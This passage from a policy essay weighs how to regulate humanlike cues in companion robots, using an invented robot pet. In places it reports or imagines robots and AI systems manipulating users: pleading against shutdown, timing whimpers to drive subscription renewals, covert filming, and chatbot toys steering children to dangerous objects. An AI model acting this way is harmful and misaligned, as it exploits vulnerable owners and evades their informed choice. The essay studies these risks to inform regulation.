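The same measures encourage companies to develop services for child care and companionship for the elderly, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. 段 and colleagues write that the measures target improper manipulation of users, not emotional expression or humanlike appearance as such. They also doubt that a body makes emotional manipulation worse. They think a voice or text with no body can attract more emotional projection because it leaves more to the imagination, whereas a robot's main additional risks are physical injury and recording in private rooms. They offer no experiments to support this, and the evidence is mixed on whether physical presence leads people to attribute more understanding and feeling to a machine.

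The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces the measures with other government departments. Where no other law sets a penalty, serious violations carry a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. These fines are small for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

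Another set of Chinese rules from 2026, on ethics review, requires an additional expert review for certain systems that strongly affect people's emotions. 段 and colleagues think companion robots may be among these systems. A Chinese national framework of standards from the same year, for humanoid robots and other physical AI, covers matters such as collisions and emergency stops.

### Voluntary standards

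The documents that come closest to regulating cues are voluntary. In 2010, experts brought together by two British research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), drew up five principles of robotics. The fourth is that robots are manufactured artefacts, that nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and that their machine nature should be transparent. A version for general readers applies this to the illusion of emotions and intentions, so it covers a robot pet's whimper. But the principle opposes the illusion only when it is used to exploit people. A robot could therefore purr to comfort a resident, but should not purr to sell her a subscription.

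BS 8611, a guide from the British Standards Institution, gives designers a method for finding and reducing ethical hazards, much as they already do for physical ones. The hazards include deception through a robot's behaviour or appearance, and unnecessary "anthropomorphization", which here means humanlike design. A designer following the guide would have to ask what Pip's eyes are for, but the maker could answer that they make Pip pleasant to live with. The guide doesn't specify how large the eyes may be.

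The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, publishes two relevant standards. IEEE 7001, from 2021, defines levels of transparency that a maker can aim for and an assessor can check. At the lower levels users get clear documentation, and at a higher one they can ask the robot why it has just done something. Such an explanation would help Pip's owner understand why it came into the kitchen, but it wouldn't stop Pip from looking lonely. IEEE 7014, from 2024, covers "emulated empathy", meaning systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions. It fits Pip's mood number and purr better than any of the chatbot laws do. The standard sets out ethical practices for developing such systems but doesn't prohibit them.

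ISO 13482 is an international safety standard for personal care robots, such as machines that fetch things or help people walk. It deals mainly with physical hazards, and the 2014 edition excludes robot toys. Following it is voluntary, but in the EU makers can use it to help show that a machine meets legal safety requirements.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it apply to a physical robot? | Does it limit eyes, movement or pet-like behaviour? | Who enforces it? |
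|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Binding | Yes, if it uses AI | No, but a lifelike robot must come with a disclosure | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Binding | Yes, if it uses AI | Only as part of harmful manipulation | National authorities |
| EU toy regulation | Applies to toys from August 2030 | Yes, if it is a toy | No, but makers must assess risks | National authorities |
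| EU machinery regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Some home robots | No, and it can call for expressive behaviour | National authorities |
| US FTC Act, section 5 | Binding | Yes | Only if unfair or deceptive | FTC |
| California and New York chatbot laws | Binding | Yes, if it converses like a companion | No | Injured users; attorney general |
| Chinese interim measures | Binding | Probably, if it talks like a person | No | Cyberspace Administration and other departments |
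| EPSRC principle, BS 8611 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Nobody |
| IEEE 7001, IEEE 7014 | Voluntary | Yes | 7014 covers simulated emotion | Nobody |
| ISO 13482 | Voluntary | Yes, but not toys | No | Nobody |

### Cues that no rule reaches

If Pip's maker removed the language model and microphones but kept the eyes, fur, purr and "loneliness" number, with fixed rules controlling its behaviour, the California and New York laws would no longer apply because Pip couldn't hold a conversation. The Chinese measures wouldn't apply either, because Pip would imitate only an animal. Both articles of the AI Act would probably also stop applying, because a program that compares a number with 60 hardly counts as AI. Pip would still whimper after an hour alone and settle when its owner stroked it, so she would have as much reason as before to think it had missed her.

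Even with the language model in place, no binding rule in the table specifically limits the size of Pip's eyes, its blinking, its simulated breathing, the warmth of its fur, the uneven pauses in its movement or the slow growth of its apparent trust. Its voice may sound fully human, provided the maker makes any legally required disclosure. General laws against deception and manipulation could apply to any of these cues, but only if an authority or a court found that the maker had used the cue to mislead or harm people.

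Similarly, a company may have to explain in a privacy notice that Pip's camera records at night, but none of these rules specifically requires Pip's displayed eyes to stay open while it is recording.

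## Should such cues be limited, and by what rule?

No binding rule specifically stops Pip, the invented robot pet, from whimpering for company after an hour alone. People who want such a rule often argue that the whimper deceives the owner. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, made the argument about Aibo, which Sony's publicity called a "true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, put more weight on harm. Their combined case has four premises:

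1. The cue signals a mental state. Pip's whimper signals loneliness.
2. The robot doesn't have that state.
3. The cue leads the owner to believe that it does.
4. Her false belief harms her, or wrongs her even if she never suffers from it.

If all four are true, a maker who intends the false belief, or could have foreseen it, has done something wrong.

The two versions differ over the last premise. Sparrow thinks people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, but one that matters when a delusion leads someone to put time and energy into a worthless relationship. He imagines a virtual-reality machine that delights bedridden grandparents by convincing them they are out dancing and skiing. He expects most people to object to this, which suggests that happiness isn't enough.

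Sharkey and Sharkey object to illusions only when they do harm. A child might come to prefer a robot to friends because the robot always gives way, or relatives might visit a grandmother less because she seems to have company. People might also give a robot a job it can't do, such as minding a child, when it can't tell whether the child has picked up scissors for a craft project or to poke into a toaster.

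The ethicists Sorell and Draper count a robot as deceptive only if its makers intend people to take it for a real human or animal. Other writers reply that it makes no difference whether the maker meant to deceive anyone. Birds leave the viceroy butterfly alone because it looks like an inedible monarch, for example, though the butterfly intends nothing.

### Which premise the critics reject

Danaher rejects premise 2, or at least the critics' confidence in it. He argues that nobody can look inside another person's mind, so outward behaviour is the best evidence that anyone has feelings. If a robot behaved consistently and in every relevant way as if it cared, people would be justified in treating its care as real. Painted eyes wouldn't be enough, because an observer could soon find out that the robot didn't react to things put in front of them.

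Pip would probably fail his test too, since it whimpers and settles but does little else that a lonely animal does. Danaher also underrates the evidence from Pip's program, which plays a sound when a number reaches 60. That is a reason to doubt that Pip is lonely, regardless of what it is made of.

Premise 2 is much weaker when applied to understanding, because a cue that suggests understanding may be accurate if the robot has a current language model. Sparrow says his argument would no longer hold if robots acquired real personalities.

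Damiano and Dumouchel, whom Danaher discusses, reject premise 1. They see an emotional cue as a way for two parties to coordinate their actions, not as a report on a hidden inner state. If Pip whimpers and then stops when its owner strokes it, on their view the cue has worked, and she needn't have believed anything false. But by that standard, a whimper that got her to buy a digital treat would also have worked. Danaher notes that someone who holds their view can still object to cues that conceal an ulterior motive.

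Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, disputes premise 3. He compares affection for robot pets with the emotions people feel about fictional characters, and argues that it need not involve the sentimentality Sparrow deplores. One Aibo owner, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, fits his account. She felt too guilty to sell one of her robots to a buyer with $850 in hand, although she said that "intellectually, you realize they don't have feelings".

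Sparrow answers that someone who loves a robot as she would a real pet must be subconsciously mistaken about it. This claim is hard to test because nothing the owner says could count against it. Most healthy adults are more likely to be playing along than mistaken, so premise 3 is more plausible for young children and people with dementia.

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, regards a companion robot as a performance that the designer, the machine and the user put on together. He would replace the question of whether the robot's feelings are real with whether the performance is good for the people in it. By that standard, a friendship with a robot might suit adults but not young children. He also counts the company that wants the user's data among the performers, which an account focused on the owner and the robot could miss.

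A magic show works because the audience knows it is a show. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that very young children, or older people with cognitive limitations, understand that a robot is also putting on a performance. Even an owner who does understand this needs to know what Pip can detect if they rely on it to notice a fall.

### Feigned feelings and hidden abilities

Danaher objects much more strongly to a robot that hides an ability, such as a working camera, than to one that signals a feeling it lacks. He argues that a company selling a robot as a friend takes on some of a friend's duties, including loyalty. He suggests asking whose motives the robot's signals serve, and names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters for another man to sign.

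The public may share his ranking. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study in which 498 people judged robots that deceived someone. A care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would soon be home, a cleaning robot filmed a visitor without her knowledge, and a shop robot pretended to be in pain. People disapproved most of the secret filming and least of the lie to the patient. But the deceptions differed in setting and purpose, and people dislike secret filming whether or not a robot does it.

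### The case for comfort and convenience

Many people want what these robots offer. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) is hostile to robot dogs, but it quotes someone who lost a dog, can't face losing another and thinks a robot would be perfect. Another likes the idea of a pet that "doesn't need feeding, doesn't need exercise, and doesn't die in a dozen years". Sparrow adds that robots needn't cause allergies, don't scratch children and can be switched off when the family goes on holiday. He concedes that a robot may be some frail people's only chance to enjoy anything like a pet.

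Most of these benefits don't depend on a false belief. Someone who buys a robot because it can't die knows that it isn't alive.

Comfort is a harder case, because a purr may soothe a person more if they half believe it. Wang and colleagues describe carers who got a person with dementia out of bed by saying that the robot cat was waiting. Dementia care already involves such untruths. In one of their examples, a man told his wife he was going shopping because she became upset whenever he said goodbye. Some ethicists accept distraction and small distortions more readily than outright lies, which they would use only as a last resort. Someone who accepts the husband's lie can hardly object to the purr merely because it misleads.

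There is only weak evidence that the illusion itself comforts people. In a large Australian trial, a working robot seal had little advantage over one that didn't move or make a sound. But there is also little evidence that purring harms anyone, so a general ban on such cues would take away something many people enjoy, with uncertain benefit.

Sparrow replies that the chores are part of what makes a real pet rewarding. He also says that if contentment were all that mattered, it would be simpler to give lonely old people antidepressants or opiates. These points show that a robot is a poor substitute for a dog or a visitor, but they don't show that someone who has neither would be better off without the robot. The more serious danger is that a care home will buy robots instead of employing staff, and giving the robots smaller eyes would not prevent that.

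### Why not just limit the eyes?

A law could set a maximum size for a robot's eyes, but it would first have to define an eye. Two dots on a screen can look like eyes, and so can a pair of headlights. It would also have to say how much difference eyes make, and that depends on the robot's other cues. Suppose people rate Pip's capacity to feel from one to seven, with these invented results:

| | No purr | Purr |
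|---|---|---|
| **No eyes** | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| **Eyes** | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Removing Pip's eyes lowers the robot's rating by 0.5 if it is silent and by 1.5 if it purrs. A limit strict enough for the purring robot would be stricter than necessary for the silent one. The experiment with a moving cube found a similar effect in a real robot, where the effect of the eyes depended on the direction of movement.

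A maker could also compensate for smaller eyes with more expressive head movements or simulated breathing. A ban could remove a useful cue, since a robot's gaze can show people where it is about to move.

Even a complete list of robot features would miss some cases. Sharkey and Sharkey describe people with dementia who mistook ordinary baby dolls for real babies, tried to feed them and gave up their own beds so the dolls could sleep. The five rules below avoid most of these problems because they don't set limits for particular body parts.

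### Disclosure only

Pip could keep all its cues if its maker only had to tell people the truth about them. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from humans, and European law already requires Pip's maker to say that Pip is an AI. Scheutz suggested that the law should require robots to remind users continually that a robot is a machine without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that this would prevent attachment, and they worry it would spoil the comfort some people get from a robot pet.

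The best evidence for disclosure is the Dutch experiment in which telling children what the NAO robot lacked changed their beliefs about its mind but made no clear difference to their feelings of friendship towards it. That is a good result if the aim is to correct beliefs without reducing harmless affection.

Disclosure is easy to provide, but a maker can satisfy a loosely worded duty with a statement that is true but useless. Pip could say "I'm only a robot" in a small, sad voice, which would itself suggest that it has feelings. Someone with dementia may also forget the disclosure within hours.

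### Matching cues to abilities

*Talking with Robots* proposed a strict version of this rule, matching every cue to the robot's weakest ability. The microwave-meal experiment gives this proposal some indirect support, because speech slightly raised people's opinion of a robot's practical abilities. The experiment didn't test whether a better-matched voice would have prevented the mistake.

The rule works best when an inspector can test the ability, for example by checking whether Pip's eyes close only when its camera is covered, or whether it can recognise the mug it seems to be looking at. But there is no accepted test for loneliness. A strict inspector would therefore have to forbid the whimper and the purr, and people would lose any comfort those sounds give. A more lenient inspector might accept the maker's claim that the whimper accurately reflects a number called "loneliness" in the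 robot's software. Any maker whose robot lacked such a number could easily add one.

Matching every cue to a robot's weakest ability can also lead people to underestimate it. If Pip had to sound simple because it has no hands, people would think it understood less than it does.

### Limits for children and people with dementia

Sharkey and Sharkey would prohibit sensitive uses, including robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people, unless the maker had convincing evidence of benefit. On 24 November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year moratorium on toys with built-in AI chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026), it covers making, distributing and selling them, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

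New York cited a consumer group's tests of toys for children aged 3 to 12. *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the toys talked about sex, told children where to find dangerous objects at home or acted upset when a child had to leave. Only the last behaviour is a false show of feeling. According to GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026), the state's moratorium on AI chatbot toys starts on 22 February 2027, and whether it covers a toy depends on whom the toy is for and what relationship its software is meant to sustain. It does not cover a bear that only plays recordings, so a maker could presumably still sell one that plays recorded crying.

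Protecting these groups makes sense because they are less able to tell the character a robot plays from the machine. But a ban would take robots away from the children and care-home residents who benefit from them. Wang and colleagues want more attention to the preferences of people with dementia themselves, since carers and researchers usually make such decisions for them. A limit on products also can't control what a nurse says about the robot.

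Manufacturers could most easily avoid such a limit by relabelling the product. Pip's maker, for example, could call it a companion for adults and sell it in a plain box. More than twenty years ago, Sony insisted in its publicity that Aibo was not a toy, although Sparrow suspected that most buyers thought it was. Regulators would therefore have to consider who uses a robot as well as its packaging.

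### Banning particular uses

A law could allow a robot to whimper but forbid the company to use the whimper to stop an owner cancelling her subscription. Sharkey and Sharkey propose a similar law, which would stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to manipulate them into buying things. Danaher's duty of loyalty supports a similar limit, and China already forbids companion services to prolong a conversation when the user wants to leave.

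The main experimental support is the study in which the robot NAO begged people not to switch it off and some left it on. But nobody had to pay to keep NAO running, so it is a guess that a similar plea would sell subscriptions.

Owners would lose almost nothing under this rule, since few would miss being begged for money. Some companies could lose revenue, but only revenue they had gained by pleading. However, a whimper's purpose is hard to prove. If a company let software adjust Pip's behaviour to increase renewals, the software might make Pip whimper in the last week of the month because that had increased renewals before, even though no one had written a plea.

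A well-drafted ban would therefore keep billing data away from the program that controls Pip's behaviour. An inspector could check compliance by comparing two identical robots, one of them three days from the end of its subscription. If that one whimpered 14 times a day and the other six, the company would have to explain the difference.

### Testing what users believe

Sharkey and Sharkey want robot makers to show in advance that a product won't cause psychological harm, just as drug companies have to provide evidence before they sell a medicine. They also suggest a quality mark. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics, a campaigning organisation, has piloted one based on eight principles, including transparency and well-being.

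A narrower version of their proposal would test users' beliefs. People like the intended buyers would live with Pip for a month, then answer questions with known answers, such as whether it can see with its eyes shut, whether it will notice a fall and whether it gets hungry.

Suppose the law allowed no more than 10 per cent of users to believe wrongly that Pip detects falls. If 2 of 50 testers believed it, the true share could plausibly be from 1 to 13 per cent, so the maker couldn't be confident that Pip met the limit. If 10 of 200 believed it, the range would be about 3 to 9 per cent, and Pip would pass. Recruiting 200 households for a month is expensive, especially for a small company, and a major software update could make the result out of date.

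A maker could also cheat by recruiting engineers as testers or coaching testers on the answers. An independent body would need to choose the testers and repeat the test after updates. The test should cover only beliefs that affect decisions, because a person who says Pip was lonely may only be playing along.

The case for this rule rests on evidence that researchers can measure such beliefs and that explanations can change them. That evidence does not show that testing would reduce harm. Research on chatbots has a similar gap. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) covered 22 studies and found little work connecting the observed effects of humanlike cues to specific advice for designers or lawmakers. Compulsory tests would at least produce some of the missing data.

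### What would change in Pip

| Rule | What the maker would change | What could stay |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Pip says at set-up that it is a machine, can't detect falls and doesn't miss anyone | Every cue |
| Matching cues to abilities | A shutter covers the lens whenever the eyes close; under a strict reading, the whimper and purr go | A fluent voice, if Pip understands well and the rule doesn't tie the voice to its weakest ability |
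| Limits for children and people with dementia | No conversation in a children's version; no sales to care homes without evidence of benefit | The adult version |
| Banning particular uses | Pip can't plead over a purchase or cancellation, and its behaviour program can't see billing data | The whimper for company, the purr and the eyes |
| Testing users' beliefs | Whatever testers misunderstood in a way that could hurt them | Any cue that doesn't cause such a mistake |

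For adults who know what they have bought, banning particular uses of these cues has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. The ban addresses the manipulation that companies have most reason to attempt, but still allows robots to purr. Disclosure is a small enough burden to require as well, provided it covers specific limits, such as whether the robot can detect a fall and what its cameras can do.

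Robots for young children and people with dementia warrant stricter rules, because disclosure is least reliable for these users and they are more likely to sincerely believe that a robot understands or feels. Some of these users may benefit from a robot, so requiring evidence of benefit before sale is better than a permanent ban. For claims about safety or privacy, testing what users believe would be worth the cost, whoever the buyer is.

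Such a test also deals with combinations of cues better than a limit on eyes could. If 60 of 200 testers thought Pip couldn't see them with its eyes shut, the maker could fit a shutter, add a light or redesign the face, then test again. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which cue caused the mistake.
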